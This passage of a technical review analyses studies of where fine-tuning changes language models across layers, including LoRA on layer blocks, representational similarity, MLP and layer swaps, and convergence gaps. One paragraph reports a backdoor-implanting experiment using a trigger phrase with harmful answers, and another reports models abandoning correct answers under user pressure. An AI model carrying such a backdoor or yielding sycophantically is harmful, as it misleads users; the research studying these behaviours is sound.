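In both models, one direction has a share of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the effective rank is 1.65 in each. CKA is only 0.47, because topic dominates the base model's arrangement and format dominates the tuned model's. The real change is much smaller and could also be hard to see in the effective-rank curves, where a difference of a few per cent between the models is tiny beside a fivefold drop from the middle layers to the end. CKA does not show whether topic or format gained share, so the late drop in OLMo 2 could involve surface information, abstract information or both.

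### Next-token accuracy, weight changes and layer swaps

Zhao and colleagues used three further tests to find where the model adapts to its task. In the first, they predicted the next token from each layer. In the 32B model, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, rose above 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14, and fell to 0.52 by the final layer. This method resembles the logit lens, though they call it probing. It shows where the next token becomes readable, which may not be where fine-tuning changed the model.

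For the second test, they fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how far the attention weights in each layer moved:

weight change = √(Σ ‖W after − W before‖²)

In the 13B model, the weight change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last, which they attribute to a stronger training signal near the output. Layers with larger weight changes also had less similar hidden states (the correlation between weight change and cosine similarity was −0.79). This correlation is weak evidence of a direct link, since both measures change steadily with depth.

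In the third test, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. Replacing the first fifth of the 13B base model's layers with the tuned versions lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They infer that the knowledge added by fine-tuning is mainly in the middle layers. On 1,000 questions, however, these differences would amount to one, two and three answers, which is too few to show where the knowledge is. The test is better evidence that the two models' layers are largely interchangeable on this benchmark.

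### LoRA on a block of layers

Their last experiment restricted training to chosen layers using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing a model's original weights and training only a small correction to each selected matrix:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

Here r is the rank of the correction and α sets its strength. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the number in W. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly from the base model.

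Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal blocks and added LoRA corrections to some or all of them. The table compares the fine-tuned models' scores on the GSM8K maths problems with the scores that Walsh and colleagues published for the base models.

| Model | LoRA on all layers | LoRA on the best block | Relative depth of that block | Published base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
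| 7B | 28% | 37.5% | 0.2–0.4 | 67.5% |
| 13B | 27% | 30% | 0.2–0.8 | 75.1% |
| 32B | 29% | 32% | 0.2–0.6 | 78.8% |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22 per cent on the 13B model and 25 per cent on the 32B model. On the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for training all layers. The depths in the table assume that blocks are numbered from the input. Most of the paper implies this numbering, but it calls the 7B model's best block "upper-middle".

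The paper's abstract gives the 7B gain as 10.2 per cent, but the two scores are 9.5 points apart. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. The 7B gain is far larger than that, but the larger models' 3-point gains are not. Choosing the best of several blocks by its test score also tends to exaggerate the advantage.

### Better learning or less damage

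All the LoRA scores are far below those published for the base models. Walsh and colleagues also report that the GSM8K training problems were already in OLMo 2's training data, so the base models had probably learned much of what LoRA was supposed to teach. Different test conditions, such as the solved examples Walsh and colleagues put in the prompt, could explain part of the gap. The scoring may also have missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

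If fine-tuning lowered the scores, however, training the middle block may have produced the best scores because it did less damage. Testing the untuned models under the same conditions would help distinguish this from better learning.

Another result in the paper fits the second explanation. Zhao and colleagues measured the 13B model's perplexity on prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. It was 14.53 for the base model, 14.54 after training layers at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8, and 14.70 after training all layers. They interpret this as better retention of earlier knowledge. It also means that the model trained in the middle layers stayed closest to the base model, which could already solve most GSM8K problems according to published scores.

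The training settings could also favour the middle block. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared standard LoRA with nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, differed by up to a factor of ten between methods. With the rate tuned for each method, peak scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of one another. The paper did not study blocks of layers, but using one learning rate throughout could distort that comparison too, because a rate that suits six layers may be too high for 32. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each choice of layers.

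The evidence for a broad middle region is also mixed. When Zhao and colleagues divided the 13B model into ten blocks and tested it on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements, they obtained these scores:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 45.0 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

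They conclude that training works well between 20 and 80 per cent of the network's depth. But block 7 did no better than block 1, and block 8 did worse, so the useful range is closer to 20 to 60 per cent. If the task was a choice between hateful and harmless, every score in the table is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Stable layers and useful layers

Other experiments support the claim that training only the early or late layers works poorly, but not that training the middle layers works better than training the whole network. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve its reasoning. Training 16 middle layers out of 48 balanced these two goals better than training early or late layers did. It was about as good as training all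 the layers, or slightly worse.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used perplexity on Chinese instructions to compare ways of choosing which 12 of 36 layers to train. The reported differences imply a perplexity of about 15.0 for the last 12 layers, 14.0 for the first 12 and 12.3 for the paper's own selection. Training all 36 layers gave a much better result, 5.75. A third approach, in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), selects the layers that contribute most to changes in the model's internal representations. It halved the number of trainable parameters, while performance on maths and coding tasks fell only slightly or improved. Training a subset of layers can therefore be enough, but the results differ on which layers are best and on whether restricting training helps.

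Zhao and colleagues call the middle layers both stable and critical, which is consistent because the two terms describe different models. In the released fine-tuned models, the middle layers are stable in that their hidden states are close to those of the base models. The middle layers are called critical because new models improved most on GSM8K when training was limited to them. A small change at a relative depth of 0.3 can affect the computation in every later layer, whereas a large change in the last layer can affect only the output. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to where training is most useful, which weakens Doimo and colleagues' case for giving late layers more capacity.

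The LoRA experiment trained new corrections for a different purpose, so it cannot show that changes in the middle layers are why the released models follow instructions. The layer swaps do test the released models, but they had almost no effect. A GSM8K score is also too narrow to support the paper's broader claim that alignment is localised in the middle of the network. The score depends on whether the final number is correct, so it could rise through better reasoning, less forgetting or a more consistent answer format. Researchers could distinguish these causes by scoring the reasoning steps and the answer format separately, then testing the same trained models on instructions unrelated to maths.

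## Why late layers change most, and whether that change matters

Researchers first saw in BERT that fine-tuning changes late layers more than early ones. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared the 12-layer BERT-base with versions fine-tuned on three tasks. Their measure, like CKA, compares how two models arrange the same tokens. After training on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 with the original. Training on SQuAD, which asks for the answer to a question in a passage, changed little up to layer 7, but training on dependency parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, probed fine-tuned models for word class and phrase boundaries.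 In most versions of BERT the probes kept their accuracy up to layer 9, but in RoBERTa and XLNet they began to lose it at about layer 5. These results only indirectly support the idea that late layers change most, because probe accuracy does not measure how far the hidden states have moved. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning largely preserves how the examples were originally arranged in space.

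Merchant and colleagues suggested that late layers may change most only because they receive larger updates. Training calculates how each weight should change by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers. This signal, the gradient, can shrink before it reaches the early layers. If this is the cause, the pattern is weak evidence about what the layers represent.

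### The slope of change in 15 models

Billa tested this explanation in an April 2026 preprint, using 240 fine-tuning runs across 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models include encoders such as BERT, decoders from the OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 and CodeGen families, Mamba, and the recurrent network RWKV. All the runs used the same Wikipedia text, but some continued the model's original training objective, such as predicting the next token, and others trained the model to produce sentence embeddings.

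Before and after training, Billa ran the same 290 short texts through each model and calculated the Procrustes distance between the two sets of hidden states at seven relative depths, from 0.10 to 1.00. A straight line through the seven distances gives the slope:

distance at depth d ≈ slope · d + constant

In OPT-125m, for example, next-token training moved the hidden states by 0.01 at depth 0.10 and by 0.28 at the output, and the slope was 0.208.

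In the main set of 190 runs with standard training, the slope was positive in all but one, a CodeGen run with a slope of −0.03. The set-up explains some of this consistency, because a fifth of the runs froze the bottom half of the layers and another fifth used lower learning rates for earlier layers. Both choices favour change near the output. However, the slope was also positive in every run that trained all the weights at a single learning rate.

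The models differ in how much of the change occurs at the end. By CKA, the last of the seven depths accounted for 41 per cent of the total change in BERT-base, 47 per cent in Pythia-160m and at least 98 per cent in GPT-2 and OPT-125m. These shares depend on the measure. Summing the Procrustes distances for OPT-125m after next-token training gives only 56 per cent.

The slope also depends on the new objective. Before any training, Billa calculated how each objective would push the last layer's hidden states and compared this with the original objective's push. In eight of nine models, objectives that differed more from the original tended to produce steeper slopes. A steep slope can therefore reflect an unfamiliar task as well as the model's structure.

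### Equal updates for every layer

To separate the size of the updates from other causes, Billa repeated 20 of the runs with an equal-step control. After each training step, the control rescales every layer's update so that

length of the update / length of the layer's weights = 0.001

where length is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an early and a late layer both have weights of length 100, and an ordinary step moves the early layer by 0.02 and the late one by 0.5. The control multiplies the first update by 5 and divides the second by 5, so both layers move by 0.1. Each update keeps its direction.

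If late layers change most only because of larger updates, the slope should disappear under this control. If it remains, something else must contribute. Billa also ran the control on two larger models, and the results for next-token training differ from model to model:

| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
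| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

With equal updates, the slope became steeper in OPT-125m, so larger late updates cannot be its only cause. In Pythia-160m, the slope fell to zero, although the middle layers changed most. The distance was 0.37 at depth 0.10, 0.96 at depth 0.40 and 0.48 at the output, and a straight line cannot represent this rise and fall.

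Even where the slope remains, it may come from accumulated updates rather than specialised late layers. The hidden state after layer 12 reflects the updates to all twelve layers, while the state after layer 1 reflects only those to the first layer and the token vectors. Equal updates could therefore produce a rising profile. Billa did not test equal-sized updates in random directions, which would show how much of the slope comes from accumulation.

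The control also makes the total change much larger. At depth 0.40 of Pythia-160m, the distance was 0.09 after standard training and 0.96 with equal steps. Over more than 15,000 steps of this size, the updates to a layer's weights add up to about 15 times the length of the weight vector, although updates in opposite directions cancel. The two kinds of run therefore differ in how much the model changed overall, as well as in how the updates were spread over the layers.

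### Sequential and parallel blocks

Billa relates the split in the small models to the way a layer combines attention and the MLP. In a sequential block, as in OPT and GPT-2, the MLP reads the hidden state after attention has added to it:

h′ = h + attention(h), then new state = h′ + MLP(h′)

In a parallel block, as in Pythia and CodeGen, both parts read the same hidden state:

new state = h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

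In the main equal-step test, which covered five models across all the objectives, the slope stayed clearly positive in 10 of 12 cases for models with sequential blocks, but in only 2 of 8 for models with parallel blocks. Billa suggests that sequential blocks make layers specialise more by depth, because each part builds on the output of the one before.

The larger models do not fit this account well. With equal steps, Pythia-1.4B has a steeper slope than OPT-1.3B, the reverse of the order in the smaller models. Billa concludes that the difference between block types is not a fixed property. Block type may not have caused the difference at all, since the OPT and Pythia models also differ in their training data and tokenizers. Each equal-step figure comes from a single run, so chance could also explain part of the reversal.

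### Contrastive training

The control had its largest effect on contrastive objectives, which teach a model to give related inputs similar embeddings. SimCSE pulls together two slightly different embeddings of the same sentence and pushes the embeddings of other sentences away. Barlow Twins also makes the embeddings of two versions of a text similar, and it penalizes embeddings whose dimensions repeat the same information.

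| Model | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal steps | Barlow Twins, standard | Barlow Twins, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.546 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | 0.332 | −0.233 | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.849 | −0.006 | 0.648 | 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.418 | −0.106 | 0.283 | −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.397 | −0.146 | 0.278 | −0.159 |

SimCSE lost its positive slope in all four decoders, and Barlow Twins lost it in the two with parallel blocks. Billa's explanation is that contrastive training sends almost no gradient to a decoder's early layers, so the control magnifies a mostly noisy signal until those layers move as much as the late ones.

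The distances support this reading. After SimCSE training with equal steps, they lie between 0.97 and 1.13 at every depth of GPT-2, out of a maximum of 1.41. The control destroyed much of the original arrangement throughout the network, leaving little room for a slope across depth. For contrastive training of decoders, the result is good evidence that small early updates normally protect the early layers, but weaker evidence about how the layers differ in function.

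None of the 240 runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the main ways of turning a base model into a chat model. Next-token training on Wikipedia is closer to continuing the original training. The released OLMo 2 models also change most near the output, but it is unknown whether they would still do so if each layer received equal updates. Billa, the preprint's only author, also acknowledges that the control equalises changes in the weights but not their effects on the output.

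### Large changes and useful changes

If the layers that change most are the ones a task needs, training only those layers should work well. Billa placed LoRA adapters either on the layers with the largest changes or on the same number of random layers, with equal numbers of trainable parameters. In Mamba, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base, they did worse at predicting masked words, with a loss of 2.440 compared with 2.305 for random layers. Spreading the adapters over all layers gave a loss of 2.257 and also did best in most of the other comparisons.

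Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's layers from the bottom up during fine-tuning. On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, the model needed more than three trainable layers. Changes near the output are therefore enough for these tasks, but not essential, because a version of BERT with only its first six layers came close to the full model on both.

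Durrani and colleagues compared models without their top six layers to models without their bottom six. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI was 86.4 per cent with all 12 layers, 84.4 without the top six and 61.6 without the bottom six. On sentiment, removing the top six lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The top half, which changes most according to the rule, was therefore the easier half to do without. However, removing layers also creates unfamiliar inputs, which probably exaggerate the difference.

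### Predicting the critical layers before fine-tuning

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which layers would matter from the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, they calculated

neighbour similarity = average CKA between the layer and the k layers on either side

A low value means that the model's representations change sharply at that depth. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their earlier versions, and measured the loss on test data. A layer is critical if restoring its group raises the loss a lot.

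Liu and colleagues did this with five chat or instruction-tuned models and five datasets, including general instructions, maths problems and common-sense questions. Each model's ranking of layers was fairly similar across datasets (average correlations of 0.61 to 0.87), so they call the critical layers "data-oblivious". Neighbour similarity predicted the ranking well, with rank correlations of −0.51 to −0.97 with the loss after restoration, so layers at sharp transitions tended to be the critical ones. For the base model LLaMA-2-7B, the correlations were only −0.31 to 0.15. The method may therefore work for further tuning of a chat model but not for turning a base model into a chat model.

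In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the sharp transitions lie between layers 8 and 14 of 32, at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.44. This need not contradict the rule that late layers change most, because a small early change may matter more than a large late one, as in the LoRA experiments on OLMo 2. Liu and colleagues describe the critical layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but their test measures the effect of undoing the modification.

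Interventions during training support the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues trained only the five layers of this model with the lowest neighbour similarity, the test loss fell faster than when they trained only the five with the highest. They also tried to implant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on harmful instructions, half of them paired with a trigger phrase and a harmful answer. The attack succeeded in 35.0 per cent of tests after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7 per cent when they froze the five layers with the highest similarity, and 9.0 per cent when they froze the five with the lowest.

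Because this model's representations change little after layer 15, the layers with the highest similarity were probably late ones. The experiments may therefore show only that earlier layers have more influence than late ones. Five other layers from the first half of the network would have been a fairer comparison. The rank correlations may also reflect only depth, because both quantities vary smoothly with it.

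Liu and colleagues also examined what the critical layers represent. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they removed the largest principal component from the hidden states while the model answered multiple-choice questions. The meaning stayed the same in 87 per cent of the answers, but 62 per cent gained, lost or changed a stock phrase such as an opening "Sure!". In one example, removing the three largest components made the model assess each option in turn instead of giving a conclusion. The largest component at this layer therefore seems to represent the form of an answer, which is surface information, and the next two seem to represent something more abstract. The evidence about those two is thin, because it comes mainly from that one example.

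### Causal importance by edge attribution patching

Li, Sen and colleagues (September 2026) compared representational change with causal importance layer by layer in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task.

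They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge connects one component's output to the input of a later component. For each text, the researcher prepares a corrupted copy that lacks the information the task requires. In the copy of the film review "a sometimes tedious film", a mask replaces "tedious".

Activation patching with values from the corrupted text would need a separate run for each of thousands of edges. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

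score of the edge from u to v = | average of (gradient at v's input · change in v's input due to u) |

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if v's input changed slightly. If the corruption changes that input by 2 units in a direction where each unit changes the preference by 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, so it can be wrong when the change is large.

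Li and colleagues selected the 400 highest-scoring edges and checked them with actual activation patching. Patching these edges lowered performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random edges. In a second test, models that kept only the 400 highest-scoring edges retained at least 90 per cent of their performance.

The results of the two checks are hard to reconcile. If 400 edges account for nearly all of the effect, a random 400 from a much larger set should include few of them, and patching that random set should do little harm. The large drop it caused suggests that the patching itself was disruptive. The checks support the claim that the top edges matter more than random ones, but not a precise ranking of layers.

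In all four models and on all the tasks, the hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, as measured by CKA. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. Li and colleagues measured this concentration as an entropy from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread equally over all layers). The entropy was 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and higher for changes in the attention patterns. They conclude that the distribution of important components across layers is largely uncorrelated with the distribution of change.

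"Uncorrelated" is a strong word for this evidence, which consists of plots and entropies rather than a correlation calculated across layers. Entropy ignores the order of the layers, so two distributions can differ in entropy and still peak at the same layer. The plots do show that the layers whose attention changed most are often not the ones with the most important edges. But they compare importance with changes in attention patterns, which may not match the changes in hidden states.

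A mismatch would also be unsurprising, because edge attribution patching measures how much the tuned model relies on a component, whether or not fine-tuning changed it. A head that detects negation may be essential for sentiment and have worked the same way since pretraining. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing whether the change itself matters, because they restore the earlier layers.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues examined the effect of changing important components. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When they froze the shared components and trained the rest of the model, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 per cent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried. Changes to these components can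 therefore have large effects on behaviour, wherever they are in the network. Some of the gain could come from training fewer weights, since Li and colleagues did not test freezing an equal number of random components.

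## When base and instruction-tuned models settle on a prediction

Fine-tuning can change the depth at which a model settles on its next token, even when the token stays the same. Two models might both end by giving "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent, but one might reach 85 per cent at layer 20 and the other only at layer 30. In *The Convergence Gap*, a preprint from May 2026, Zhou compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned models settled later. The MLPs in the late layers had the most influence on this delay.

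### The distance to the final prediction

Zhou used the logit lens and the tuned lens to read a next-token prediction from every layer, then compared it with the same model's final prediction. If p is a token's probability at the layer and q its final probability,

convergence gap = Σ p · log(p / q)

where the sum runs over all tokens. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, and it is 0 when the two predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If a layer gives them 50 per cent each and the model ends at 90 and 10, the gap is

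0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

By a layer that gives 80 and 20, the gap has shrunk to 0.04.

Each pair came from a different family (DeepSeek-V2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3), and the models in five of the pairs have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. In all six pairs, the tuned model's gap stayed larger than the base model's until late in the network. Each model is compared with its own output, so a difference in which tokens the two models choose would not by itself explain the result.

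### Confidence, templates and the choice of text

The gap also depends on how confident the final prediction is. If the model in the example ended at 99 and 1 instead of 90 and 10, the same undecided layer would have a gap of 1.61 nats. Tuned models are often more confident, including when they are wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that, on 22,267 factual questions, five instruction-tuned models gave wrong answers with at least 95 per cent confidence 10 to 35 times as often as their base models did.

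Zhou therefore matched positions in the text where the two models had similar final confidence, entropy and lead of the top token over the second. In the late layers, the gap was still larger for the instruction-tuned models, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

Two other measures do not use the final prediction. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the predictions of neighbouring layers. It was 0.052 higher in tuned models. The second is the number of times the top token changes in later layers. It changed 0.203 more times per position in tuned models, or about one more time for every five tokens. These measures avoid the problem of confidence, but they still rely on a lens, so a change in the format of the hidden states can look like a change of prediction.

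The remaining control gives both models the same continuation to read. As the comparison of methods showed, more than half of the difference in this test depended on the chat template. The result also depends on which model wrote the continuation:

| Author of the text | Template for the tuned model | Extra gap in the tuned model | After matching the final predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Yes | 1.181 | 0.548 |
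| Tuned model | No | 0.549 | 0.202 |
| Base model | Yes | 0.610 | 0.025 |
| Base model | No | 0.429 | 0.012 |

On the base models' text, almost no difference remains after matching, and both confidence intervals include zero. Zhou treats this test as weak because the matching was less exact than planned. With the template, the interval (−0.183 to 0.233) is also wide enough to include a moderate effect. Without the template, its upper end is 0.064, well below the 0.202 for the tuned models' own text. Later settling may therefore be specific to the kind of text that tuning taught the model to write. This would fit the finding that the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched on web text but not on instructions. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* locates that mismatch in the late layers.

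### Exchanging MLPs

To find the layers behind the delay, Zhou exchanged MLPs between the models while keeping the text and everything else in the host model fixed. Each exchange covered about 40 per cent of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the early block was layers 0 to 12, the middle block 9 to 21 and the late block 19 to 31. DeepSeek was left out because it sends each token through only some of its many small MLPs, which makes an exchange harder to interpret. The table gives the average change in the gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats:

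| Exchange | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Inserting late MLPs from tuned models into base models made the base models settle on a prediction later, and doing the reverse made the tuned models settle earlier. The direction of these effects was the same in all five model families, but their size varied widely. Inserting base MLPs changed the gap by −0.142 in OLMo 2 and −1.015 in Qwen 3.

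The random control had almost no effect (+0.003), so the size of the edit alone does not explain the result. But it is a weak control, because a random change is unlikely to favour any particular token. Late MLPs from a model tuned for an unrelated purpose would be a stronger control.

Zhou also repeated the exchange with six blocks of different widths and positions, on 600 prompts. Putting the whole late block of tuned MLPs into the base models increased the gap by only 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.189. The reverse exchange, putting base MLPs into the tuned models, still reduced the gap by 0.625. But replacing a narrower block before the late one also reduced it by 0.384, slightly more than replacing the last and smallest block did (0.347). The evidence that late tuned MLPs contribute to the delay in tuned models is therefore fairly good. The evidence that they can create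 the delay in a base model, or that the effect begins at a particular layer, is much weaker.

The comparison also favours late blocks because the gap is measured in the last fifth of the layers, which the late block contains. A late edit changes those measurements directly, while an early edit affects them only through many unchanged layers. When Zhou measured the gap within the exchanged layers instead, base MLPs reduced it by 2.674 nats in the block before the late one and by 1.605 nats in the late block. These two figures are not directly comparable either, since gaps tend to be larger further from the output, but they show that the ranking of the blocks depends on where the effect is measured.

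Zhou tested whether the late MLPs also affect what the model writes, choosing Gemma 3 4B because it had responded strongly to both exchanges. Other models might therefore show a smaller effect. Replacing the tuned model's late MLPs with the base model's lowered its average score for assistant-like style from 4.73 to 3.93, and the unaltered model won 94.7 per cent of 225 blind comparisons. With early base MLPs, the style score was 4.75. The share of answers in the requested format fell from 57.4 to 41.2 per cent.

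The effects on knowledge and reasoning were less clear. Accuracy fell from 51.7 to 48.3 per cent on 60 multiple-choice questions, a difference of two answers, and rose from 85.0 to 92.5 per cent on 40 reasoning problems, a difference of three. The late MLPs therefore seem to affect the style and format of Gemma's answers more than their content, although samples this small could hide a moderate loss of knowledge.

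### Late layers after base or tuned layers

Tuned late layers may have an effect only when their input comes from tuned earlier layers. To test this, Zhou (2026) cut base and tuned models at about 60 per cent of their depth and combined the early and late parts in all four ways (*Same Targets, Different Computation*). The swapped parts consist of whole layers, including attention.

Both models first continue the same prompt until they choose different tokens. At that position, the margin is the score of the tuned model's token minus the score of the base model's token. An invented example shows the calculation:

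| Earlier layers | Late layers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2 |
| Base | Tuned | −1 |
| Tuned | Base | −1 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 2 |

Replacing the base model's late layers with tuned ones adds 1 when the earlier layers come from the base model and 3 when they come from the tuned model. The interaction is the difference, 2. In this example, neither tuned half is enough on its own to make the tuned model's token win.

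Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits (units of token score) when they followed the base model's earlier layers and 2.439 when they followed the tuned model's. The difference between these figures, called the interaction, was 1.680 logits and was positive in every pair. The tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the top prediction in 22.3 per cent of cases after base layers and 51.3 per cent after tuned layers.

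Less than a third of the late layers' effect thus remains without the tuned earlier layers. This is good evidence against locating instruction following in the late layers alone, although they do contribute something on their own. The rest of the effect cannot be assigned to either half. In the example, tuned earlier layers also add 1 when followed by base late layers and 3 when followed by tuned ones, so the interaction of 2 could equally well count as an effect of the earlier layers.

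Part of the interaction might come from damage caused by joining two models. If joining them erased their preferences, both mixed combinations would have a margin of 0. With margins of −1 for the base model and 3 for the tuned one, the interaction would then be 2 even though the halves had no meaningful connection. Zhou ruled out one form of mismatch by rotating one model's hidden states to fit the other's, which left the interaction almost unchanged (1.609 before and 1.615 after). The interaction also persisted when the cut was moved, measuring 1.667 with a cut at 40 per cent of the depth and 0.843 at 90 per cent.

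OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths, shows almost no interaction, which is better evidence that joining layers from two models does not automatically create one. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits after the base model's earlier layers and 3.275 after its own. They work well on the base model's hidden states, perhaps because the base model already does much of the necessary maths in its earlier layers. The late layers still need not contain all of OpenMath2's maths ability.

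Zhou then looked for a cause by fine-tuning two base models to give the same answers in plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. Some runs requested the format in ordinary words, and others used an invented code such as "DAX". The interaction was 5.56 logits higher with codes than with ordinary words in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 higher in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of runs. A plausible reason is that the earlier layers have to learn what each code means before the late layers can produce the format. But the interaction was negative in five of the six Llama runs, so the experiment supports only a relative increase, not a general rule that new instructions make late layers depend on earlier ones.

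### Exchanges that implicate earlier layers

Other behaviours depend even more on early or middle layers. The table shows results for the same four combinations from Laubrock's stitching experiments on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The results are for textbook summaries in Apertus 1.5 8B. A sensitivity of 0 is chance, and a negative sensitivity means the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

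| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 |

Tuned layers 1 to 8 lower the sensitivity by 0.93 when base layers follow them and by 0.63 when tuned layers do. The tuned later layers raise it, by 0.16 after base early layers and by 0.46 after tuned ones. The early layers therefore account for the whole decline on this test. The size of the effect is uncertain because one mixture did worse than either complete model, and because small disturbances can reorder texts when a judgment is close to chance. On short chat messages, putting eight early base layers into the tuned model removed the effect of tuning, but putting eight early tuned layers into the base model did not produce it.

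Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. The final reinforcement-learning stage strengthened this tendency in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. When they swapped only the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after that stage, the effect of the suggestion moved 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu, random sets of layers did about as well if they included layer 17, which contains an attention head important for this behaviour. New random sets that excluded all the layers already implicated moved the effect less than 30 per cent of the way.

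*Weight Patching* (2026) studies instruction following by exchanging weights and hidden states between base and tuned models. The results suggest that neurons in shallow layers supply a signal about the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later parts turn it into a response. This would explain why late layers look important but are not sufficient.

### Commitment to a token and abstract content

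A layer can have a large convergence gap even after the meaning of a text is settled, because the wording of the reply may still be open. If a user asks for a recipe, for example, a middle layer could already represent the dish, the request and the required format while "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" are all still likely first words. Later settling in tuned models could therefore reflect either longer processing of meaning or a later choice between phrasings. The loss of style and format in the Gemma test fits the second explanation better.

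Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer from which the top token no longer changed, comparing correct and incorrect factual answers that models gave with high confidence. Both kinds of answer followed nearly the same course, and the token became fixed only at a relative depth of 0.85 or more. The depth at which a prediction settled therefore indicated little about its content, even about an abstract property such as truth.

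Testing the link to abstraction requires measuring the content separately. Researchers could train probes for the requested format or topic at every layer of both models. If the property becomes readable at the same depth in both but the tuned model still settles on its prediction later, the delay probably concerns wording. An intervention could also test whether the model uses the information. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) exchanges hidden states between two prompts that differ only in their instruction, then looks for the layer at which the effect on the answer changes abruptly. Running that test on a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning also shifts the depth at which the model processes the instruction.

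## Features and activation differences before and after fine-tuning

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features from a model's hidden states. Researchers can then check whether each feature responds to wording or to meaning. Counting both kinds at every layer of a base model and its fine-tuned version would show directly where fine-tuning changes their proportions. Studies so far cover parts of that comparison, mostly at one to three layers.

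### From hidden states to features

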